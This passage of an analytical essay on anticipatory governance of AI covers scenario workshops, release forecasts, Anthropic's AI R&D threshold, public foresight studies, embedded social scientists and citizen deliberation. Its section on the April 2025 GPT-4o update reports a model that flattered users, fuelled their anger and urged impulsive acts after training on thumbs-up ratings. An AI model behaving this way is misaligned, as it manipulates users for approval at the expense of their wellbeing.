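5. They return to the present and look for choices that would work out well in several of the futures. The laboratory might decide to start with treatable diseases.

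If the method works, it does so by making researchers notice a choice they had been making without discussion, so nobody has to say which of the four futures is most likely.

According to Guston, all three workshops gave the researchers useful strategic guidance, and the one on diagnostics led scientists to change the focus of their research. A change in the research itself is better evidence than a change of outlook. But Guston directed the centre that ran the workshop, and he doesn't say in his article what the scientists changed or whether an ordinary planning meeting would have had the same effect. The laboratory was also still developing its device, whereas a company with a trained model has fewer choices left, mostly about access, safeguards and timing.

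### The forecasters OpenAI consulted before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Before releasing the model, it recruited outside expert forecasters to study what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would intensify competition, lower safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner. OpenAI asked them how changing the timing of the release, the publicity around it and how the company sold access would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

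The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and it disclosed the forecast in the system card it published with the model on March 14, 2023. It said concern about acceleration was one reason it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. It also doubted that quieter publicity would achieve much when anyone could try a model's striking new abilities.

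Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day, and Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public a week later. Both companies had been preparing products since ChatGPT's success in late 2022, so neither launch proves the forecasters right. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, so that half of the forecast can't be scored. OpenAI published no probabilities or estimates of how much a delay would help, and it described its method as experimental.

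Even a precise forecast would not have been enough to make the decision. Forecasters can estimate how much a delay would slow a race between companies, but they have no special authority on whether a slower race is worth six months without the model's benefits. OpenAI consulted experts about the effect on the race but decided itself whether the delay was worth it.

### A threshold that expectation can trigger

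Anthropic has since written a forecast into its rules. Its threshold for AI research and development is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

The second condition applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration. To count as double, the new rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

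Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Because gains multiply from year to year, doubling that rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year, rather than 18. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, since twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress.

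Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision dealt with a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, no matter how much slower progress would have been without AI. The threshold is meant to identify the start of a process in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate.

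The word "expect" addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because a company that waited to observe a doubling might have to build its safeguards while the technology was already advancing twice as fast. But the policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be, or how soon it must expect the doubling to come, so outsiders can't tell when the company should have declared the threshold met.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, gave outsiders some evidence about the pace of AI progress at the company. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that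 the report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold on November 10, in an amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The company wrote that it relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's estimate isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic could also have based the declaration on observations of current models, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

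According to METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason given the threshold's purpose, but the redactions leave a citizens' panel, or any other outsider, with little way to check the estimate.

### When people outside the companies imagine the future

Company threat models start from harms that specialists already recognise. Several researchers have instead asked large numbers of people to imagine what AI might do to them.

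For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of EU countries in the summer of 2023 to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news five years later. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot. The writers were news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and people who worked in information technology. The researchers blocked pasting to discourage chatbot use and discarded stories that were off topic or seemed machine-generated, which left 119 of 156.

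The stories covered ten broad kinds of impact, from lost jobs to political manipulation and damaged trust. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being, content creators about the quality of journalism, and technology workers about hacking. Earlier expert assessments had listed misinformation and misuse, but the stories added the economic pressures and moral trade-offs that people in the news business would face. In one, a journalist has to decide whether to save time with a tool he knows may be unreliable, which shows why a competent person might publish an error that appears in a list only as "inaccurate output".

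*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) used the same method with 106 people in the United States, who could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. About 44 percent of the stories included a benefit to individuals. Fewer than 5 percent described a benefit to society, while roughly a quarter described a harm to it.

Most of these writers worried more about how relying on the technology would affect people than about faults in the technology. They described people losing creativity, critical thinking and the ability to deal with others, and asked which activities should remain human. Kieslich and colleagues found that this last concern went beyond earlier assessments, which had focused on tangible and measurable risks. One participant feared that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. A company that sets thresholds only for measurable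 harms would struggle to include any of these concerns.

In *Particip-AI*, a study presented in 2024, Mun, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to balance ethnicity, age and sex. Participants first thought of uses for an AI system like those available then and for a much more capable one five to ten years away. Each person then chose one use and described its benefits and the harm it could do if misused and if it failed. Next, they described who would gain and who would lose if nobody ever developed it. Finally, they decided whether developers should go ahead.

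The participants named several harms that expert lists omitted or covered in less detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. Psychological harms, such as manipulation and damage to mental health, were among their most common concerns. Even so, 83 percent wanted their chosen use to go ahead.

Participants' views on *not* developing a use predicted whether they supported it better than their views on developing it. They tended to support a use if they saw large harms in going without it, and to oppose it if they saw large benefits in going without it. Participants often mentioned less dependence on technology, new skills and more contact with other people as such benefits. Company risk assessments rarely consider what people might gain if a product never appeared. The link between these views and support is only a correlation,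 though, and general attitudes may explain part of it. Among those who opposed their chosen use, 55 percent thought that even the weaker system should not exist, compared with 14 percent of all participants.

Lay people also overlooked harms that experts had listed. None of the 119 stories about news mentioned AI's environmental harm, perhaps because the instructions focused on the media. Mun and colleagues also found that few participants mentioned environmental harm or the treatment of workers who prepare training data. The evidence therefore supports adding public foresight to expert assessment rather than replacing one with the other.

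These samples are also a limited guide to what "the public" foresees. All three studies recruited people through Prolific, an online platform that pays participants, so they excluded anyone without the skills or access to use it. In the news study, only 35 of the 119 writers took part as ordinary news consumers. Participants read a short description of the technology but did not question experts or discuss their answers with one another, so the results don't show what they would conclude after deliberation.

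### Planning who looks ahead, and at what

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, argue that computer scientists often treat anticipation as prediction and stop once they have listed some risks. They propose a process called P-FAGE, which stands for planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. Planning comes first because it determines what the later stages can find. It consists of five decisions, which they illustrate with an imagined chatbot for US military veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor:

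- **Who takes part.** Transgender veterans and social scientists might notice that the chatbot excludes some users or responds badly to sensitive subjects.
- **What counts as part of the system.** A team that includes the counselling service in its analysis can ask whether veterans will come to depend on the chatbot and stop seeing counsellors.
- **Which outcomes to look for.** Officials might point to heavy use of the chatbot to justify cuts to in-person care, even if the software works perfectly.
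- **Which methods to use.** Deliberate attacks on the chatbot and workshops with veterans will uncover different problems.
- **How to respond.** The team has to weigh in advance whether the chatbot should contact the police in a crisis or turn to support that the veteran has chosen.

A frontier developer makes the same decisions when it writes its safety framework, though it usually involves only specialists. By the time a model is ready for testing, the company has decided which harms matter, who will look for them and what it will do if the results are bad. A public panel that sees only the test results is therefore consulted after most of the planning is done. Its members could still comment on whether a risk is acceptable, but they could not easily assess whether the company had looked for the right risks.

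Katzman and colleagues drew the process from a review of research in future studies, safety engineering and anticipatory governance. The veterans' chatbot is hypothetical, so it illustrates what the process is meant to catch but is not evidence that a real team would catch it. The researchers acknowledge that careful anticipation takes time and money that companies under competitive pressure may not want to spend. They propose that regulators examine a developer's process after an AI tool causes harm, and hold the developer liable if it skipped a stage or did one badly. A company could still complete the stages without taking them seriously, but it would leave records for an investigator to check.

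### Do imagined futures distract from the present?

Nordmann objects to anticipation partly because he thinks people who try too hard to imagine the future become worse at seeing what is already happening. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was old, but it surprised policymakers because they expected future energy to come from the latest scientific breakthroughs.

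Nordmann objects to anticipating a world that technology has transformed. The people living there will have changed along with their tools, so he thinks it would be paternalistic to judge those tools by present values. He accepts preparing for accidents, such as training firefighters for a plane crash at a nuclear power station, because planes do crash in the world as we know it. He also argues that rising sea levels extend a trend scientists can already measure, whereas a machine that reads minds depends on breakthroughs nobody has made. He would still let people discuss such a machine, provided they treat it as a proposal and ask whether they want it, instead of preparing for its arrival.

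Guston replies, in a passage Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future "may well contribute to the perpetuation of present injustices". On this view, people exercise their freedom when they speculate about where a technology may lead. Nordmann thinks that by speculating they give up some of that freedom, because they accept that the technology will determine the course of events and that they can only adapt.

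AI foresight can keep much of what each side wants by covering only plausible extensions of today's systems, used in institutions much like today's. Within that limited horizon, the task is to identify particular hazards and opportunities rather than predict how everything will turn out. For instance, one can argue that capable AI agents would tend to concentrate power in large technology platforms, given how those platforms already operate, without claiming that this is inevitable. A shorter horizon also keeps attention on systems that people can still influence.

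This answers Nordmann fairly well for release decisions, because the model already exists, and so do the hospitals, schools and criminals that might use it. Testers can also try the model before release. AI reaches the public faster than most technologies, since a company can add a new model to software that millions of people already use. Waiting to see what happens is therefore riskier than it was with nanotechnology.

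The answer is weaker for AI that automates research. Limiting the horizon means assuming that future systems will resemble current ones and that society will stay broadly stable in the meantime. Both assumptions become harder to defend as progress speeds up. If the rate of progress doubles, a panel looking five years ahead has to imagine changes that would once have taken ten. Nordmann's advice is more useful then, because people can decide whether they want a company to automate its own research without first agreeing on what would follow.

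### How well foresight has worked

There is little evidence that scenarios improve decisions about technology. Guston's diagnostics workshop changed what some scientists worked on, but had no comparison group. Respondents to the three surveys named harms that expert lists had missed, but none of the surveys tested whether a developer would act on them. A better test would be to give scenarios to some product teams and not others, then have independent reviewers compare the changes each team made.

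Accuracy is a poor measure of anticipation, because a team that foresees a harm may prevent it and so make its own prediction false. Katzman and colleagues therefore suggest judging how a team looked for problems and whether it acted on what it found. Algorithmic bias may be an example. Researchers warned early that automated decisions would discriminate against minorities, and the damage so far has been smaller than many of them feared, partly because developers and officials responded to the warnings.

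Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked against results, and several prominent ones have been too low. In 2021, forecasters working with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

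Predictions about AI's effects on society have often erred the other way, by expecting too much too soon. Carmakers and technology firms promised driverless cars for around 2020, years before any such service operated on a large scale. Commentators warned that AI-generated fakes could overwhelm the 2024 elections, but this did not happen. An ability measured on a test can appear suddenly, but its effects also depend on laws, habits and how people respond.

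Because of these errors, organisers who base a release panel's scenarios on the typical expert forecast may describe models that are out of date before the panel reports, and social effects that take much longer to appear than the scenarios suggest. At least one scenario should therefore have abilities arriving well ahead of the forecasts, and another should have people adopting powerful models slowly.

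## Integration: bringing other disciplines into technical decisions

Scenarios change a technology only if the people building it act on them. Integration is meant to help by bringing social scientists and humanists into the developers' daily work. The best-documented method is Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), which Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed from a 33-month study inside an engineering laboratory.

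STIR targets the "midstream" of innovation, after a funder has chosen a project and before regulators or customers see the result. Researchers make many small choices at this stage and regard most of them as purely technical. Fisher calls the gradual changes of direction that result "midstream modulation".

### How STIR works

A social scientist joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks. Interviews at the start and end use the same questions, so that the answers can be compared. In between, the visitor meets each participant about once a week to talk through a current decision under four headings:

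- **Opportunity:** the decision that the participant has to make soon.
- **Considerations:** whatever bears on it, including cost, time, safety and other people's expectations.
- **Alternatives:** other ways of dealing with it.
- **Outcomes:** the likeliest choice and what could follow from it.

*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes strict limits on the visitor's role. The visitor asks open questions and may return to any heading, but may not introduce values, preferences or suggestions. At the end of each session, the participant checks the visitor's notes and interpretations.

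STIR researchers then look for three stages. First, social factors influence a decision without anyone noticing. Next, the participant recognises that influence. Finally, the participant may change what they do because of it, though many never reach this stage.

### A gene, gloves and lab coats

*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) reports on two STIR studies, at Delft University of Technology and Arizona State University. Schuurbiers spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratories and worked closely with four doctoral students in molecular biology.

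One student had to choose whether to insert a human gene or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He and his supervisors had discussed technical matters, such as how well each gene would work. He told Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene because it was "a bit … safer". Schuurbiers asked why the source mattered if a gene was only a sequence that a machine could reproduce. The student replied that it was partly a question of image, but also that human DNA "is still from that person". He would have minded less if the laboratory had synthesised the DNA from a human sequence.

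The conversation brought out a moral reservation that the student had not raised with his supervisors, and another way to do the experiment. It did not change his decision, since he had already settled on the mouse.

A different exchange did change behaviour. Schuurbiers noticed that researchers wore one plastic glove over another to keep acrylamide, a harmful chemical, off their skin, but then opened cupboards without taking off the outer glove. He pointed this out at his last laboratory meeting, where the group had invited him to present his findings. The argument that followed spread to lab coats, which hardly anyone wore despite the safety rules.

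A few days later, several people had started wearing lab coats. One researcher explained that chemicals had often splashed their clothes while a clean, ironed coat lay on a chair. They had been meaning to wear it but expected it to look odd. After the meeting, they saw a colleague wearing one and realised they would not be alone.

The researcher already knew the rule and agreed with it but was reluctant to stand out, so more information would have made little difference. An outsider could raise the subject more easily than a junior colleague. But wearing a coat takes almost no effort and protects the wearer, whereas delaying a model costs its developer money and mostly protects other people.

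Schuurbiers distinguishes learning to solve a problem within one's existing values, as with the lab coats, from learning to question those values, as in the talk about human DNA. He considers the deeper discussions especially important for social responsibility, but values them mainly for the reflection they prompted rather than for visible changes in practice.

He also interviewed four other students at the beginning and end of the studies without working with them in between. These "controls" are a weak comparison because there were only four, and they belonged to the same research groups as the participants, so his visits could have influenced them too.

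### Twenty laboratories

The two studies were part of a programme of 20 that the US National Science Foundation funded to test whether STIR would work in varied settings and in less time than Fisher's original study. Ten doctoral students from nine universities each joined two laboratories in similar fields, usually in different countries. In *STIR*, their annual report on the programme, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe changes in how scientists talked about their work and, less often, in what they did.

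Scientists commonly began by denying that they made decisions at all. "We don't really make decisions around here," the director of a genetics laboratory told one of the doctoral students. A participant in the same study later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Changes in practice included these:

- A researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He switched from the wet part of the cycle, where none had stuck, to the dry part, which proved much more revealing. The idea had come up in an earlier STIR session.
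- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
- A researcher dismissed a conversation about disposing of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting on whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question, and he came to think that such talks could expose gaps in policy.

A year and a half after Schuurbiers's second study, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it related to what the student wanted from the research. If that is generally true, integration will have the least effect where public concerns conflict with a researcher's own goals.

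The evidence comes almost entirely from people involved in the programme. The doctoral students recorded the changes and supported their accounts with comments from participants and laboratory directors. Fisher had invented the method, led the programme and co-wrote the report to its funder. The laboratories had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to change than most. Pairing them allowed comparisons between places, but both laboratories in each pair received a visitor, so the comparisons do not show what would have happened without one. The twenty studies establish that STIR can change practice in some laboratories, but not how often it does so or how large the effect is.

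### STIR in companies

Business participants at the 2011 workshop that Davies reported doubted that social scientists would easily gain access to companies, but one group already had. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (2012) describes how Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer worked with five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. The five were designing a way for microbes to make a material that industry produced from petroleum at the time.

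Flipse and colleagues adapted STIR in ways that an AI company would probably also need. They signed a confidentiality agreement covering technical details and the participants' identities. They cut the weekly sessions from 12 to 10 to save the researchers' time. They also added an economic perspective to the social and technical ones, because commercial considerations influence every choice in a firm.

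By the end, all five researchers regarded thinking about social and ethical questions as part of their job. But DSM had picked the participants, and the change in how they saw their job does not show that the product changed. The study's main suggestion for making such reflection permanent is to include it in the performance indicators the company uses to judge its projects. This would fit the laboratory director's observation about which changes last, although staff might then aim only to satisfy the indicator.

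Flipse and van de Loo later used the method with three project leaders in the Dutch process industry, who discussed technical, organisational and external complications early in their projects. Starting early probably matters. When another researcher brought STIR into a clinical trial of meditation already under way, the changes were small, possibly because staff keep to a trial's fixed plan to avoid biasing its results. A release decision also comes late, after a company has chosen a model's training data and methods.

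Yaddanapudi and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the fields where researchers have used STIR. But no published study appears to have followed a frontier developer's staff through a release decision, so the best evidence of how such a company treats qualitative judgement comes from a case in which a developer handled it badly.

### The 2025 sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model it has since withdrawn. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

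A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

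OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

OpenAI also had expert testers, experienced designers of model behaviour who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well.

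The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI conceded that the release had been "the wrong call".

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the expert testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. He is right about the outcome, and OpenAI also had a reason to discount the user trial beforehand. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn them. A model trained to please people will do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good for them.

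Still, the testers' warning looks stronger in hindsight than it did in April. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens often, a rule letting any uneasy tester stop a release would block many harmless updates.

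OpenAI described its choice as either releasing the update or withholding it. In a STIR session on that decision, participants would have looked for alternatives. OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what the testers had noticed, or offered the update to volunteers first, as it later planned to do in an "alpha" phase for some releases. Sessions with the training team could also have begun earlier, when the team was deciding whether to reward thumbs-up ratings and could more easily have changed course.

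The testers already worked at OpenAI and knew how it wanted its models to behave. A psychologist in their position might have recognised the problem and explained why it was dangerous, which would have made the warning harder to dismiss. But the psychologist would have had no more power than the testers to delay the release.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These promises gave qualitative judgement a formal role it had lacked. But OpenAI did not specify whose judgement could block a release, or whether anyone had to answer a tester's concern before overruling it.

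### Who advises AI developers

AI developers have since drawn on more specialists from outside computer science. Their published rules on releases seldom give these people a formal role.

| Group | What it contributes | Formal role in published release rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's societal impacts researchers | Studies of how people use its Claude models and with what effects | No separate approval |
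| Anthropic's staff philosophers | Much of the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | No separate approval, though the constitution guides training |
| Economists at Anthropic and OpenAI | Research on AI's effects on jobs and productivity | None |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Advice on healthy use, especially by young people | None; it advises |
| Clinicians working with OpenAI | Model answers and ratings for conversations about mental health | Indirect, through tests before release |

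Clinicians have the clearest route into release decisions, because they help define the bad answers that OpenAI checks for before a release. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress by writing examples of good responses and rating those the models gave. It also said that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

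OpenAI still decides how many bad answers are too many, and clinicians do not always agree on which answers are bad. When several clinicians rated the same responses, they agreed between 71 and 77 percent of the time. An average score hides the cases where they disagreed, though these may be the ones that most need discussion.

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has eight members, including psychologists and specialists in how people interact with computers. When OpenAI announced the council in October 2025, it said it remained responsible for its own decisions. In January 2026, council members unanimously opposed a plan to let verified adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported in March. OpenAI initially kept to the plan but put it on hold indefinitely later that month. Staff and investors had also raised concerns, so outsiders cannot tell how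 much the council's opposition influenced the decision.

A team without a formal role also depends on executives' continued support. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's public mission, and moved the members to other work.

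Reorganisation can also bring a team closer to decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI moved its model behaviour team of about 14 people, who had worked on sycophancy, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training. The team gained more contact with the engineers whose choices had caused the April problem, but also came under managers responsible for delivering new models. Anthropic did the opposite in March 2026, when it grouped its societal impacts and economics researchers with its frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in a new Anthropic Institute.

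### Do embedded critics lose their independence?

Critics of embedded work fear that social scientists will lose their independence from the organization hosting them. A social scientist who needs the host's permission to stay has a reason to avoid awkward questions, and may come to share the host's view of which questions are reasonable. They might help a project run more smoothly without ever asking whether it should go ahead.

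Some outcomes that STIR researchers describe as successes support this worry. Schuurbiers suggested a more efficient way to prepare a solution, partly because such help built trust. Fisher and Guston treat articles co-written with host scientists as a sign of lasting relationships, but a critic could read the same articles as evidence that the visiting researchers had become part of the team.

STIR researchers reply that a critic who stays outside a laboratory can't see the decisions that matter or get anyone there to reconsider them. They also try to preserve their independence. Yaddanapudi and colleagues report that visiting researchers write down their choices of method and defend them to other STIR researchers. The rule against suggesting values is meant to let participants examine their own.

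That rule makes STIR easier for a host to accept, but it also limits criticism. If nobody in the laboratory considers a harm important, a visitor who may not introduce values will struggle to raise it. Schuurbiers deliberately went further. When students argued that demands for social relevance would damage science, he pointed out that private investors who wanted practical results were already funding most of their projects. His account suggests a trusted visitor can challenge a group's assumptions, though none of the students had to give anything up as a result.

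Employees of an AI company are in a weaker position than these visitors. Schuurbiers and the other doctoral students belonged to universities and left after a few months with material for a thesis, while a staff economist depends on the company for a salary, data and permission to publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was becoming the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI disputed that its research had lost its independence. One resignation can't settle the matter, but it illustrates how employees might experience the pressure.

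An outside employer and a right to publish would protect a social scientist better than the STIR protocol can. The social scientist could work under terms similar to those in OpenAI's plan for embedded assessments by outside organisations, starting while the company is still making training decisions.

Even an independent social scientist would not represent the public. Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, calls midstream modulation a form of public engagement with science, but its sessions include no members of the public. In the German COVID-19 project that Yaddanapudi and colleagues studied, one researcher at first named only project partners and companies as stakeholders, but twelve weeks later included anyone who uses public spaces. None of those people had taken part in the conversations, so the researcher still had to guess what they would want.

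## How a public deliberation on technology is run, and what it has changed

Researchers can give members of the public time to study a subject and then ask what they would want, rather than guess. Many methods for doing this descend from the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s. The Board, then a public body attached to parliament, recruited about 15 people with no special knowledge of a technology and gave them background reading. The participants met over two weekends to decide what they needed to know. At a public conference lasting several days, they questioned experts and wrote recommendations that all of them could accept. According to *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), the Board then helped bring the recommendations to parliament, the press and the public.

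Parliament did not have to follow this advice, but the Board gave citizens a regular way to reach legislators. This access depended on political support. In 2012 Denmark ended the Board's public status, and the Board became a non-profit foundation.

### From the question to the reply

Organisers elsewhere have changed the length of the process and the number of participants but kept most of the steps. Kaplan and colleagues describe a US version in detail. By 2021 their network, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), had run 40 deliberations in 18 cities with about 2,100 people.

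The sponsor usually has the most power at the start, when it helps set the question. It may ask how to introduce a technology when participants would rather discuss whether anyone needs it. In *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation*, Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne found this problem in US plans for social research on nanotechnology, which covered the technology's effects but took its benefits for granted. ECAST now begins with focus groups of 15 to 20 citizens, who discuss their hopes and concerns before they receive much information. In a trial on driverless cars, such groups raised many of the experts' concerns, ranked them differently and added some of their own. A workshop of experts and stakeholders then helps decide what the main deliberation should cover.

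Organisers next recruit participants, and many citizens' assemblies do this by lottery. They invite a large random sample, then draw from those who accept, using quotas for characteristics such as age and education. The lottery prevents organisers from picking people they expect to agree with them, and the quotas correct for groups that accept less often. Neither helps if the people who decline hold different views from those who accept. ECAST instead advertises widely, works with community organisations and uses census figures to choose 80 to 100 people, usually paying each $100. It tries to limit the number who work or campaign on the topic, because such people tend to dominate discussion. This means organisers decide who has too much of a stake to take part. ECAST does not claim that its sample is statistically representative, so a 60–40 vote at one of its forums is not an estimate of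 national opinion.

Participants receive a briefing pack two weeks before the forum. Its writers can sway the result by leaving something out, even if every statement is accurate. ECAST asks a committee of experts with differing views to review the material, and includes cards that summarise the positions of experts, stakeholders and the public. It also compares the forum's results with what the focus groups said before any briefing, which gives some indication of how much the material influenced people's answers.

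Participants sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator. In each session they watch a short video, discuss it, complete a group activity and fill in their own worksheets. Issues in Science and Technology's *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?* describes a 2017 forum in Phoenix on extreme weather, where more than 70 residents worked around posters resembling board games while state and local officials moved between the tables. Facilitators can stop a confident speaker from taking over, but they can also cut off a subject by ruling it irrelevant. At some ECAST forums, experts answer questions without talking to participants directly. This limits the experts' influence but makes it harder for participants to press them on a weak answer.

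Organisers record reasons as well as votes, because a vote alone doesn't show what would change people's minds. ECAST collects written explanations from individuals and groups, and observers take notes at the tables. If there is enough money, it also transcribes recordings. Analysts then sort this material into themes. Views that few people hold can be lost at this stage, or earlier if organisers require a consensus.

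Before the final report, ECAST shows preliminary results to experts and stakeholders and asks what it should analyse further. This makes officials more likely to understand and use the results, but it also gives them some control over which findings receive attention. The method does not require sponsors to reply to the recommendations, so a sponsor can quote the findings it likes and ignore the rest. A useful reply would accept or reject each recommendation and explain why.

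The whole process takes between 18 months and three years, far longer than the final preparations for most AI releases. ECAST's work on climate intervention, driverless vehicles and gene editing received more than $3 million over about five years.

### The 2008 forum on human enhancement

In March 2008, Guston's centre in Arizona and researchers at North Carolina State University organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum. It took place at universities in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, together with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, to improve people's abilities.

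More than 350 people applied, according to *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), an analysis by one of the organisers. The organisers selected 89, of whom about 85 started and 74 finished. They could not select at random because the volunteers were so unlike the general population. They achieved a reasonable balance of sex, race and age, but only 9 percent of participants were Republicans, compared with 27 percent of the country. Almost a third had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent nationally.

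Participants met in person for two weekends, for six or seven hours a day, and joined nine two-hour online sessions in between. Each received $500, or about $11 to $12 an hour, not counting reading time. These payments totaled $37,000. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) reports that five experts received $1,000 each. Neither sum covers the work of the staff and students who ran the forum.

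Researchers at the Arizona centre wrote the 61-page briefing, and two outsiders reviewed it, one from the Danish Board of Technology and one from a Washington policy institute. The briefing included NanoFutures scenes about printed organs, a chip that feeds information to the brain during sleep, and a system that identifies people from DNA in sewage.

Each site wrote its own report. All six groups worried about whether regulation would be effective, and all wanted more public information, including more citizen panels. Five wanted fair access to enhancements and thought funding should prioritize treating disease. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions. Three wanted to protect the right to refuse enhancement.

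Cobb compared participants' answers to questionnaires before and after the forum:

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of enhancement exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Support implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
| Oppose implants that send information between brains | 30% | 51% |
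| Oppose bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 14% | 36% |

Cobb emphasises that similar numbers of previously undecided people moved to each side of the question about risks and benefits. But among participants with an opinion, the share who thought the risks were greater rose from about 13 to 29 percent, while the share who thought the benefits were fell from about 51 to 47 percent. Participants also distinguished more sharply between preventing disease and enhancing healthy people. They became more worried about enhancement overall, yet 98 percent said they were hopeful both before and after.

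The way organisers report answers can change what a deliberation appears to show. In 2008, Hamlett and colleagues reported that the share of participants who thought insurers should pay for most enhancements had fallen from 74 to 55 percent. Cobb's later figures include participants who were unsure, and in these, support for insurers paying fell only from 40 to 38 percent, while the share who thought individuals should pay rose from 14 to 32 percent. The earlier figures seem to leave out everyone who was unsure, so readers could easily conclude that many people had turned against insurance cover, when most of the change came from people making up their minds.

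Participants' average score on six factual questions also rose from 4 to 5.3, although this learning didn't explain how their opinions changed. Cobb found little sign that groups had simply moved further in the direction most members already leaned. Over 80 percent of participants personally endorsed almost every major point in their group's report. But the forum had no comparison group, and some people who answered the first questionnaire dropped out before the second. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of reading the briefing or thinking about the subject for a month.
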